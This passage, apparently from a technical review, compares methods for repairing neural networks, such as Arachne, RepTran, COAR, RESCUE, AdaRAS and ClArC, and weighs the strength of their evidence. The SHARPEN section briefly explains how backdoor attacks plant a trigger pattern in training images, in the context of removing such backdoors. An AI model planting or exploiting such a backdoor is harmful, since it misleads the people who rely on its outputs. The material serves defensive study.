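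NeuRecover usually made far fewer correct predictions wrong than Arachne did, but it raised test accuracy in only two of nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.2 and 0.4 points. It lowered accuracy in the other seven, by up to 2.1 points. Arachne raised accuracy in one combination, by 0.03 points, and lowered it in the others, by up to 14 points. Tokui and colleagues had to write their own version of Arachne from the published description, so differences from the original may explain part of its poor results.

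### Better weights or more weights

As controls, Sohn and colleagues changed weights picked at random from the output layer and weights chosen by gradient alone. The random picks never corrected the target image, while the gradient picks corrected it in 33% of attempts on traffic signs and 23% on CIFAR-10. Arachne's full selection did better on both datasets, but the comparison was uneven because the two simpler methods could change only one weight for a single image, whereas Arachne's Pareto front can contain several. The gradient-only repairs left the networks 0.01 to 0.15 points more accurate on test images than Arachne's did.

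Ishimoto and colleagues studied the number of weights directly. Their method, RepTran, scores weights in the last feed-forward layer of a vision transformer. It first gives each neuron a score, which is the difference in the variability of its activation between correctly classified and misclassified images, multiplied by its average activation on the misclassified ones. For each of the neuron's weights, it then multiplies the gradient and the forward impact by this score and averages the two results. The search uses differential evolution, which combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps those with higher fitness.

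The tests covered 18 repairs on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The averages below come from the held-out test images.

| Selection | Weights changed | Target errors corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

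RepTran's lead over Arachne almost disappeared when both could change the same number of weights. To select any number of weights with Arachne's two measures, the researchers ranked the weights by the average of the two. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its repair rate and the share of right answers it preserved, where 1 is perfect. With 472 weights, RepTran scored 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on Tiny ImageNet, against 0.908 and 0.811 for Arachne's measures. With 944 weights, Arachne's measures were slightly ahead on both. Random selection scored 0.25 and 0.28 even with 944 weights.

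The two rankings did about equally well although they mostly chose different weights. The median overlap score between their selections was 0.13, which means they typically shared about a quarter of their weights. As with ASTRA's carrier neurons, many different sets would work. The scores evidently helped to find such sets, but this does not establish that the selected weights caused the errors. Both rankings favour weights that strongly influence the output, whereas changing a few hundred random weights out of 4.7 million has little effect, good or bad. A stricter control would draw random weights from among those with an equally strong influence on correctly classified images.

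The combined score also penalises broken answers only lightly. In all 18 repairs, RepTran made more correct test answers wrong than there were target errors to correct. In the worst case, it corrected about 12 of the 13 misclassified test images from one class, but caused the network to misclassify about 490 of the 8,634 test images it had previously got right.

### Shapley values in place of gradients

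Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, argue that many repair methods work only with certain activation functions because they depend on gradients. Their method, SHARPEN, scores neurons with approximate Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is the average change it makes when added, taken over every order in which the components could be added. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, each gets half the credit, whereas switching off one head at a time would give neither any credit.

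Exact Shapley values are impractical for a large network because there are too many possible orders, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, an approximation that needs one backward pass. At each non-linear step, Deep SHAP replaces the slope with a ratio based on the difference between the actual activation and a reference activation, much as relevance patching replaces the slope with $g(z)/z$. Like Arachne, SHARPEN then searches for new weights without using gradients. Its search method, CMA-ES, draws many random sets of changes, moves towards the best of them and learns which weights should change together.

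The main test of SHARPEN concerned backdoors, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images so that the network learns to put any image with this pattern in a class the attacker chooses. To find the responsible neurons, SHARPEN runs both the attacked network and a clean version from before the attack on the same image, and ranks neurons by the difference between their Shapley values. Requiring a clean version severely limits the method's use, because anyone who still had that network could use it instead of repairing the attacked one, and ordinary errors have no earlier clean version to compare with.

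Sun and colleagues used 1,000 test images for the repairs and measured the attack's success on the rest. Across nine combinations of network and attack, the repaired networks assigned 87% to almost 100% fewer of the images with the pattern to the attacker's class. Accuracy on normal images rose in three combinations and fell in six, in one case by 11%. All three increases were in a traffic-sign network whose accuracy after the attacks was 86% to 88%. A similar network without a backdoor had 99% accuracy, so the repairs were recovering some of the accuracy lost to the attacks.

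In one of the nine cases, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack's success by 99.1%, while changing the same number of random neurons reduced it by only 0.5%. For images that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the network, the corresponding reductions were 95.0% and 0.5%. For unequal treatment of racial groups in a much smaller network that predicts incomes, they were 90.8% and 36.4%. The top-ranked neurons therefore strongly influenced these faults.

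These results are weaker evidence about accuracy. An attack's success is measured only by the images classified into the attacker's class, so moving an image from that class to another wrong one counts as a successful correction. Reducing the difference between groups does not necessarily make more predictions correct. Accuracy fell slightly in both experiments on altered images and in all five on fairness. The researchers tested different numbers of neurons on one of the reported backdoor cases, where 20 gave the best result, and they name no separate validation set for such choices.

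### Effects measured by random ablation

All these methods score components one at a time or use an approximation. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) instead introduces COAR, a method that switches off many components at once and uses regression to estimate each one's contribution, separately for each image. In the paper's main example, the components are the 22,720 filters of the image classifier ResNet-50. Each filter is a small set of weights that the network applies across an image.

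1. Choose 5% of the filters at random, set their weights to zero and run the network on the image.
2. Record the margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. A negative margin means that the network gets the image wrong.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random sets.
4. Find the scores that best predict the margin from the filters left on.

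If $C'$ is the set of filters switched off, the prediction is

$$\text{margin}(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the score of filter $i$. Roughly speaking, $w_i$ is the average margin with the filter on minus the average margin with it off, while a random selection of other filters is off too. Filters with negative scores make the right answer less likely.

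Shah and colleagues tested COAR's scores on new random sets of filters and found a correlation of 0.65 between the predicted and actual margins. The best of four alternatives, which scored filters by switching them off one at a time, reached 0.34. The other alternatives included a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching. Gradient scores estimate the effect of removing one component. Even an exact measurement of that effect is a poor guide to removing many together, as Mishra also found with groups of neurons, so better gradients would not remove this limit. However, COAR had an advantage because the test used the same kind of random sets as its regression.

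COAR takes more computation than a gradient score, which needs one forward and one backward pass per image. COAR used 100,000 forward passes, but with a fifth as many, its predictions were still better than those from switching off filters one at a time, which takes 22,720 passes.

To correct errors, the researchers compare each filter's scores on target images, where they want a higher margin, with its scores on reference images that should stay the same:

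$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's scores on the target set $T$ or the reference set $R$, and $|T|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of images in each set. Filters with the most negative values do more harm on the target images than on the reference images. The correction only switches off these filters, without searching for new weights.

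Changing three filters was enough to correct the label of a photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". The researchers could correct every error in ImageNet's validation set this way, one at a time, with a median accuracy loss of no more than 0.2%. But the validation set has 50,000 images, so losing 0.2 points to correct one image would mean about 100 more errors than before. The researchers also used the same image to locate the fault and to measure whether the correction succeeded.

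Their experiments on weak subgroups are a better test of whether corrections carry over to new images. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, a network did worst on waterbirds shown against land. The researchers scored the filters using ten such training images and ten others, and chose how many to switch off by accuracy on the worst subgroup of a validation set. Switching off 210 filters raised test accuracy on the worst subgroup from 64% to 83% without lowering overall accuracy. In a network that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities, they used 20 images of blond men and 20 others to find 26 filters to switch off. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 47% to 85%, while overall accuracy, which had been 96%, fell by 5%.

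Shah and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that localisation helps editing, contrary to what Hase and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible, since Hase and colleagues rewrote weights instead of switching components off. It is still unclear how much the compute-intensive scores mattered, because the subgroup experiments had no random control and did not try choosing the filters with scores that take less compute.

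### Fine-tuning on the same images

The studies also differ in which images they used at each stage and in how fairly they treated ordinary training as a rival.

| Method | Located the fault | Chose the correction | Measured the result | Ordinary training as a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne, five errors at a time | Wrong training images | The same, plus 200 right ones | The same images for repair rate, test set for accuracy | Same images, but test accuracy decided when to stop |
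| NeuRecover | Repair set | Repair set | Test set | Retraining from scratch on the original data plus repair images, with no separate tuning |
| RepTran | Repair set | Repair set | Test set | Fine-tuning of the same layer on the target errors, with no separate tuning |
| SHARPEN, backdoors | 1,000 test images | The same images | Remaining test images | None on the same images |
| COAR, subgroups | 20 or 40 training images | The same, plus a validation set | Test set | None on the same images |

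Retraining was much more disruptive than Arachne but also more accurate. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on cats it had misclassified as dogs corrected 549 test errors and introduced 452 new ones, a net gain of 97 images, compared with eight for Arachne. On clothing images, retraining gained 19 correct answers and Arachne lost 22. Sohn and colleagues used test accuracy to decide when to stop retraining, which made it look somewhat better than it should. But they also call their version of retraining too simplistic, so a better one might have gained more.

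Tokui and colleagues found the same pattern. Retraining raised accuracy in all nine of their combinations, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, and corrected more errors than NeuRecover every time. In three of the nine, it also broke fewer right answers. NeuRecover had an advantage when the aim was to correct one type of error, breaking 0.2% to 2.0% of right answers while retraining broke 2.3% to 12.7%. Even so, retraining corrected more of the target errors in all six of these tests and raised overall accuracy in four, compared with two for NeuRecover.

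The NeuRecover researchers argue that new errors can create a lot of work even when accuracy rises. In a safety-critical product, engineers may have to investigate every failure and explain why it is acceptable, and after retraining they have to start again with a different set. This is a good reason to prefer a small, local change, but it means giving up some of the accuracy gain from retraining.

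Two versions of fine-tuning, neither of which ranks individual weights, also did surprisingly well against RepTran. In the first, Ishimoto and colleagues trained the same feed-forward layer until it correctly classified all the target images in the repair set, of which there were at most 56. On new images, this corrected more target errors than RepTran in 15 of the 18 cases, and its repair rate was on average 10% higher in relative terms. The researchers say that it overfitted, because its break rate was on average 20% higher. But much of that average comes from one case in which the break rate more than tripled. This version broke fewer right answers than RepTran in ten of the 18 cases and took 84% less time on average. The second version fine-tuned the layer for a single pass and then used linear programming to correct the remaining errors. Its repair rate was 5% higher than RepTran's and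 its break rate 20% lower, though it took about 50% longer.

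## Switching off or retraining located neurons in language models

In image classifiers, fine-tuning a whole layer did about as well as changing selected weights within it. Language models have far more weights to choose from and more abilities to damage, so choosing the right weights could matter more. Liu and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests, using their method RESCUE. They measured its effects on the repair questions, on rewordings of them and on separate benchmarks, and compared it with changing randomly chosen rows and with ordinary fine-tuning.

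RESCUE uses gradients to train its on-off switches for rows of feed-forward weights. It does not use RelP or any of the other scores described earlier, so it tests whether correcting located components works, but not whether RelP could have located them.

### How RESCUE finds and retrains rows

The method needs both wrong and right answers from the model. For each wrong answer, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a corrected version with as few changes as possible. In one example, the original model takes 20% off a $200 leaf blower by subtracting $20. The corrected version subtracts $40, adjusts the total and leaves the rest alone. The method uses the model's right answers unchanged, as examples of what the repair should preserve.

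A row turns the input of its matrix into a single number, and its switch multiplies that number by

$$m = 1 - \text{clip}\left(2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_0 - z}{\tau}\right) - 1\right).$$

Here $z$ is the number that training adjusts, $z_0$ is its starting value, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the switch responds. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and "clip" replaces negative values with 0. At the start $\sigma$ is 0.5, so $m$ is 1 and the row works normally. If training lowers $z$ by $1.1\tau$, $\sigma$ rises to 0.75 and $m$ falls to 0.5.

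When the model runs, however, each row is either fully on or fully off. RESCUE turns off rows whose $m$ is below a threshold, up to a limit for each matrix. This rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass skips it and uses the gradient of $m$ (the straight-through estimator). The procedure has four stages.

1. **Search.** RESCUE trains the switches to make the corrected answers more probable while keeping the model's own right answers probable. The weights stay fixed.
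2. **Refinement by reinforcement learning.** During the search, the model always sees a correct text up to the next token, but in use it has to continue from its own mistakes. RESCUE therefore samples four answers to each question and scores them for the final result and the quality of the reasoning, which another language model judges. It adjusts the switches to favour answers that score above the average of the four. If an adjustment would harm the preserved answers, RESCUE removes the harmful part of it.
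3. **Pruning.** RESCUE turns rows back on in groups, starting with those it had switched off least firmly. A group stays on if accuracy remains within a set tolerance on both the wrong and the right examples.
4. **Restricted tuning.** All the rows are switched on again, and RESCUE trains only the located ones on the corrected answers. Every other weight stays fixed.

The first three stages search for rows that help when switched off, while the last stage gives those rows new weights. As with neurons A and B in the pens example, the best rows to switch off may not be the best rows to give new weights.

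### From the repair questions to other benchmarks

The table gives accuracy before and after each correction, with rows in order of increasing distance from the repair questions. The first two rows are averages over five sets of questions per model.

| Test | Correction | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern sets, including training questions | Rows switched off | 1.8% → 89.0% | 19.6% → 94.2% |
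| The same questions, reworded | Same rows switched off | 9.8% → 24.8% | 28.6% → 74.8% |
| GSM8K | Rows switched off | 80% → 84% | 73% → 76% |
| GSM8K | Rows retrained | 80% → 91% | 73% → 77% |
| GSM8K | LoRA | 80% → 88% | 73% → 50% |
| MATH-500 | Rows retrained | 75% → 78% | 48% → 47% |

Gemini wrote each pattern set as 100 variations on a question that the model had failed. Switching off the located rows raised accuracy by 74 to 94 percentage points on seven of the ten sets, and by 56 to 70 on the other three. These figures cover all 100 questions, including the 80 used for the repair. If the total is 93%, the model must have answered at least 13 of the 20 test questions correctly. The lowest total, 76%, would be possible even if the model had answered all 20 incorrectly.

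On reworded versions of the repair questions, Qwen3-8B kept 17% of its original gain and Llama kept 62%. The rewording was fairly mild, since it kept the names, numbers and answers. For two of the Qwen3-8B sets, the researchers also reran the whole search on the reworded questions. Accuracy then reached 95% on both, compared with 42% and 25% when they reused the original rows. These figures again include training questions, but they suggest that the rows RESCUE finds in Qwen3-8B depend heavily on the wording.

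Fixing several patterns did not produce a general improvement either. When the researchers repaired all five patterns in Qwen3-8B one after another, average accuracy on the pattern sets reached 91%, but accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 80%. In Llama, accuracy rose from 73% to 76% on GSM8K but fell from 48% to 42% on MATH-500.

The larger gains on GSM8K came from a repair set of assorted errors. All the repair questions belonged to the benchmark's training split, so the test scores are held out. RESCUE located 1.49% of the rows in Qwen3-8B and 1.40% in Llama. Retraining these rows worked better than switching them off, especially in Qwen3-8B.

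### Whether 91% differs from 88%

The three-point lead over LoRA in Qwen3-8B is the most relevant result for the fifth premise, since LoRA worked reasonably well there. Whether chance could explain it depends on the number of test questions, which the RESCUE paper does not give. GSM8K's official test set has 1,319 questions, all of which Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, used in a similar experiment. If Liu and colleagues did the same, the standard error of the difference is about

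$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91\times 0.09 + 0.88\times 0.12}{1319}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least three points about 1% of the time. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and chance would produce such a gap about half the time.

The paper also rounds its scores to whole percentages. If the true figures were 90.5% and 88.5%, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, even with all 1,319 questions. These calculations treat the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same questions. Counting the questions on which the models disagreed would give a better test. The calculations also leave out differences between training runs, and the researchers used only one random seed.

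The 11-point gain over the unrepaired model is much more reliable, since chance would produce it only about 3% of the time even with 100 questions. The rise from 75% to 78% on MATH-500 is not reliable, because with 500 questions it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

### A gain in mathematics from medical errors

RESCUE could raise accuracy on GSM8K without removing faulty arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also used it to repair Qwen3-8B's errors on MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the repair set rose from 3.0% to 78.5%, but accuracy on the benchmark itself rose only from 59% to 60%, the same as with LoRA. The medical repair also raised GSM8K accuracy from 80% to 86%, compared with 85% for LoRA. This six-point gain from RESCUE was more than half the gain from the mathematics repair.

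The corrected answers in both repairs were concise and ended with a clearly marked result. Training on them may have improved how Qwen3-8B presents its answers in any subject. Llama did not show this improvement, and the medical repair lowered its GSM8K score from 73% to 72%.

A better prompt might have fixed any presentation problem, but the researchers did not test one. They had also turned off Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning mode. Dong and colleagues asked two smaller models from the same family to think step by step and, without any correction, measured GSM8K scores of 88.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and 92.7% for Qwen3-4B. The test conditions differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Qwen3-8B, which scored 80%, probably has some ability that its short answers don't show.

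### Training the located components or all of them

RESCUE's random control showed that the choice of rows matters when the rows are switched off. However, the control covered only two pattern sets per model, and random rows may have been a bad starting point for the search. RESCUE did not retrain random rows, or all the rows, on the same corrected answers, so the choice of rows may have contributed little to the gain on GSM8K.

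Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, made a comparison of this kind. Instead of looking for faulty components, they looked for components that favour the right answer and trained those. (Rai and colleagues, in *Failure by Interference*, also strengthen reliable components, but while the model runs, and report gains of up to about 20% in arithmetic.)

The method first finds the token at which a solution goes wrong. It gives the model the first token of a wrong solution, then the first two, and so on, and each time the model completes the solution by always choosing the most probable next token. The pivotal token is the first one after which the model's continuation reaches a wrong answer. In one problem about absent pupils, the model still reached the right answer from "6 girls were absent, but" and reached a wrong one once "no" was added. The right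 solution had "the" in place of "no".

The method then learns a mask $m$ over attention heads and feed-forward neurons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}\big) + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

A mask value of 1 doubles a component's output, and the second term limits how many components are selected. Like RESCUE, this method uses gradients to train a mask rather than to compute an attribution score for each component. Finally, Prakash and colleagues trained the selected components, at most 1.59% of the total, to raise the logit of the right token relative to the wrong one. As a control, they repeated this training without the mask, so that any component could change.

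The experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 arithmetic problems, each in 50 versions with different names and numbers. The test set had 2,000 new versions of the same problems, which is the easiest grade of held-out data. The two middle columns in the table are averages over three runs.

| Model | Unmodified | Located components trained | Any component trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
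| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Restricting the training to located components made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose by an average of 7.2 points with the restriction and 7.5 without it. The restriction also did not protect other abilities noticeably better. On four sets of scores for general knowledge and truthfulness, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.0 points in both cases.

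Finding the right token mattered more. When the researchers used the first token at which the right and wrong solutions differed, the average gain fell to 3.2 points with the restriction and 4.8 without it. In the problem about pupils, that token was a full stop instead of a comma, and the model could still reach the right answer after it. The better method locates the error in the output and only requires the model to generate text and someone to check the answers, so a black-box method could use it too.

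LoRA did better than training the located components in two models and worse in the other two. LoRA learned from the ordinary training questions instead of the pairs of tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. LoRA's accuracy also depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table shows its best result from eight rates. In OLMo-2-7B, the worst rate gave 44.2%, far below the unmodified model. In Gemma-2-9B, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005 lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 66.8%.

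In the RESCUE experiment, LoRA lowered Llama's accuracy from 73% to 50%, breaking at least 23 of every 73 previously right answers. This looks much like the failures above. Liu and colleagues give LoRA's settings only in their published code and do not mention trying several learning rates, so RESCUE's 27-point lead over LoRA is weak evidence that choosing rows improves on well-tuned fine-tuning.

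*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that training only modules with neurons specialised in a given programming language beat LoRA and caused less forgetting. This does not show that the choice of neurons was responsible, because LoRA also differs from this method in how it changes the weights, not only in where it changes them.

### Good and bad neurons

Two methods from January 2026 leave the weights unchanged and adjust a few neurons while the model runs. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) doubles the activations of neurons that help with a task and sets those of harmful neurons to zero. It locates both kinds with integrated gradients, so unlike RESCUE, it uses an attribution score.

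The metric is the probability of the right option in a multiple-choice question, relative to the three wrong options. A model can get such a question right just because it favours the letter B. The researchers therefore make three versions of each question with the options in different orders and add up each neuron's scores, which they call AQUA. For example, a neuron that favours B might score 0.3 when B is right and −0.1 in each of the other two versions, for a total of 0.1. A neuron that scores 0.2 in every version gets 0.6.

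They used just five questions per task to choose neurons. For each question, they listed the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons, and dropped any that helped on one question but did harm on another. They then chose 100 good and 100 bad neurons by total score, and changed 100 of these at a time.

On 300 questions about names, strengthening neurons chosen by the right option's probability over the whole vocabulary raised that probability by 139% on average, but it also raised the probabilities of the wrong options by 106%. When the metric included the wrong options, strengthening good neurons raised the right option's probability by 155% and lowered those of the wrong options by 23%.

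The test covered four tasks, with 100 new questions each in three versions. Li and colleagues report gains relative to the original accuracy, and the table shows them converted to approximate percentage points.

| Model | Recognising names | Splitting sentences into phrases | Judging sentiment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | +15 | +3 | +14 | +5 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | +18 | +8 | +22 | +7 |
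| LLaMA 2-13B | +7 | +7 | +2 | +5 |

Changing 100 random neurons never raised accuracy by more than about one point, so the attribution found influential neurons. However, the researchers tried different proportions of good and bad neurons on the test questions and reported the best result. This probably inflated the gains only a little, since changing only good neurons in LLaMA 2-7B gave an average relative gain of 14.3%, compared with 16.7% for the best proportions.

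The choice of test questions probably matters more. For each task, the researchers deliberately included 50 questions that LLaMA 2-7B understood and 50 that it did not. Under the formula for net gain, a correction has much more room to improve accuracy on such a set than on one where the model is usually right. The researchers also compared their method only with other ways of choosing neurons. They could easily have tested adding the five questions used for attribution to the prompt, which already contained one worked example.

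Changing neurons that appeared on the lists for more than one task improved performance on all four tasks, and accounted for about two thirds of the average gain in LLaMA 2-7B. Changing neurons specific to one task could lower accuracy on others. One set raised accuracy on common-sense questions by about 6 points but lowered it on sentiment by about 10. Another raised accuracy on sentiment by 6 points but lowered it on common-sense questions by nearly 7. Both changes therefore reduced average accuracy across the two tasks.

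### Steering neurons linked to right reasoning

The second method from January 2026, AdaRAS, chooses neurons without using gradients. Dong and colleagues sample several solutions to the same question and pair correct ones with incorrect ones. For each neuron, they average the activation over the tokens in each solution, then subtract the average for incorrect solutions from the average for correct ones. They keep only neurons whose average activation is positive in one group and negative in the other, and choose the 50 with the largest differences.

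When the model answers a new question, AdaRAS adds to each neuron's activation, at every token, a fixed fraction of the difference between the neuron's averages in right and wrong solutions. If a neuron averages 0.2 in right solutions and −0.3 in wrong ones, and the fraction is 0.3, AdaRAS adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. To avoid breaking right answers, it does this only if a small classifier predicts from the model's activations on the prompt that the answer will be wrong.

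The largest reported gains, 13.0 and 13.6 percentage points, were on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The percentages for Qwen3-1.7B look less impressive when converted back into numbers of questions.

| Test set | Questions | Right without steering | Right with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| Older AIME problems | 150 | 71 | 79 |
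| AMC 12 (an easier competition) | 91 | 60 | 64 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 149 | 115 | 118 |
| MBPP (programming) | 378 | 260 | 273 |

Three extra correct answers are weak evidence. Even if steering fixed three answers and broke none, three fair coin flips would all land the same way a quarter of the time. The researchers also searched for the best steering strength between 0.1 and 0.3 and describe no separate validation questions for choosing it. But accuracy rose on every test set, which would be surprising if steering had no effect.

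The random control supports the choice of neurons, since steering random neurons gave only 8 correct answers on AIME 2024 and 6 on AIME 2025, fewer than with no steering. But Wang and Veitch found that random components can do much better when the change to them is trained.

The neurons AdaRAS found on AIME problems worked at least as well on the other benchmarks, including programming, as neurons found on those benchmarks, with differences of about one point or less. They therefore seem to affect something general about how the model works through a problem. That is useful, but it does not identify the cause of a particular error.

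Dong and colleagues tested more black-box baselines than Liu and colleagues did. Taking the most common of four sampled answers gave 11 right answers on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, compared with 14 and 12 for AdaRAS. Adding three worked examples to the prompt gave 9 and 7. But small changes to the prompt affected scores as much as steering did. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" lowered the unsteered model's score from 11 to 7 on AIME 2024 but raised it from 9 to 11 on AIME 2025.

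Steering's benefit also depended on how the model picked its next token. In the main tests, the model always chose the most probable token, whereas the developers of Qwen3 recommend sampling from several probable ones. The researchers tried both methods with a 4-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning. When the model always chose the most probable token, steering raised the number of right answers from 13 to 15 out of 23 on AIME 2024 and from 14 to 17 out of 22 on AIME 2025. With the recommended settings, steering raised the totals over four runs from 56 to 57 out of 92 and from 66 to 67 out of 88. The recommended settings alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 63.6% to 75.0% on AIME 2025. These increases were half of steering's original gain on the first test and most of it on the second, and anyone can change the settings without looking inside the model.

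## Correcting what a classifier relies on

A network can also give right answers for a bad reason, and then its mistakes on ordinary test data do little to reveal the fault. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in a public set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and one image classifier (of an older type, not a neural network) had learned to rely on it. The classifier scored very well on the standard test pictures, but when the researchers removed the tag, it could no longer recognise the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from car to horse.

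### How a good correction can lower accuracy

Suppose a classifier must identify pictures of horses, and most of the horse pictures in its training data have a watermark. The table uses invented values to compare a network that relies on the watermark with one that uses the horse's shape.

| Pictures | Right before correction | Right after correction | Number in ordinary test set | Number in set from a new source |
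|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses with a watermark | 100% | 85% | 400 | 0 |
| Horses without one | 50% | 85% | 100 | 500 |
| Other subjects, no watermark | 95% | 95% | 500 | 500 |

The correction raises accuracy on pictures from the new source from 72.5% to 90.0%. It lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set from 92.5% to 90.0%, so someone who tested only on ordinary data would reject it.

The 85% for horses without a watermark depends on the network having learned to use shape better, which normally takes some retraining. Erasing the watermark's effect on the activations does little by itself for a picture that never had one. It helps mainly where the cue is misleading, as on a watermarked car.

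### Spectral Relevance Analysis

An LRP map shows how much relevance each pixel received. One map may reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark, but thousands of maps are too many to inspect by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups pictures with similar maps.

1. Compute an LRP map $h_i$ for every picture that the network assigns to a class.
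2. Score the similarity of each pair of maps, for example with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of $S$. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each picture a few new coordinates.
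4. Group pictures with similar coordinates and inspect each group.

If the maps formed two groups with no links between them, the first two eigenvectors could be chosen to be constant within each group. All the maps in a group would then land on the same point, however irregular the group's original shape.

SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four groups by what the classifier relied on. In one group it relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the other two on the source tag, with upright pictures in one and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy also showed that a neural network trained on the same photographs recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps by hand.

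SpRAy uses attribution to find features of the data that a classifier wrongly relies on, rather than faulty components in the network. A person still has to decide which features are bad evidence, since hurdles might be acceptable evidence for a horse in some uses but not others.

### Training on explanations

One way to act on such a finding is to penalise the network during training for relying on the wrong pixels. Someone marks the irrelevant part of each picture, and training then minimises

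$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{irrelevant}} A_p^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss, $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out a weakness of this approach. It is possible to alter a network so that its maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same, so a better map does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the cue.

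Two studies from that period strengthened the case against such training. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020) examined networks that answer questions about pictures. Training them to attend to regions people considered relevant had improved their accuracy, but training them with irrelevant regions helped about as much. The benefit apparently came from making answers harder to guess from the wording of the question. *Saliency is a possible red herring when diagnosing poor generalization* (2021) found that training networks to ignore irrelevant regions could help on shifted data, but the networks whose maps improved most did not reliably generalise best.

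Later studies mostly measure accuracy on data where the cue is absent or uninformative, which addresses the second objection. Addressing the first objection requires a control with irrelevant guidance, the equivalent of a random control, but later studies seldom include one.

### Removing the cue's direction

Anders and colleagues proposed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which changes the activations directly. After SpRAy has found the pictures with a cue, researchers compare their activations at one layer with those of pictures without the cue. The comparison yields a direction $v$, called a concept activation vector, along which the activations change when the cue is present. Both sets of pictures should come from the same class, because otherwise the direction would also capture differences between classes, such as horses and cars.

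The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces the activation $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue. Suppose that $v = (1, 0)$, $z = (1, 2)$ and a watermarked picture has the activation $(5, 3)$. The result is $(1, 3)$, so the first number drops to its usual level without a watermark and the second is unaffected. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, instead adds the cue to every picture and retrains the later layers. Once everything has a watermark, the watermark no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

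The projection is safe only if nothing useful lies along $v$. In the same example, suppose the second number carries the useful information and the estimated direction is slightly wrong, at $(0.8, 0.6)$. A picture without a watermark, with activation $(1, 5)$, then becomes $(-0.44, 3.92)$. Its second number loses more than a third of the 3 points by which it exceeded the average.

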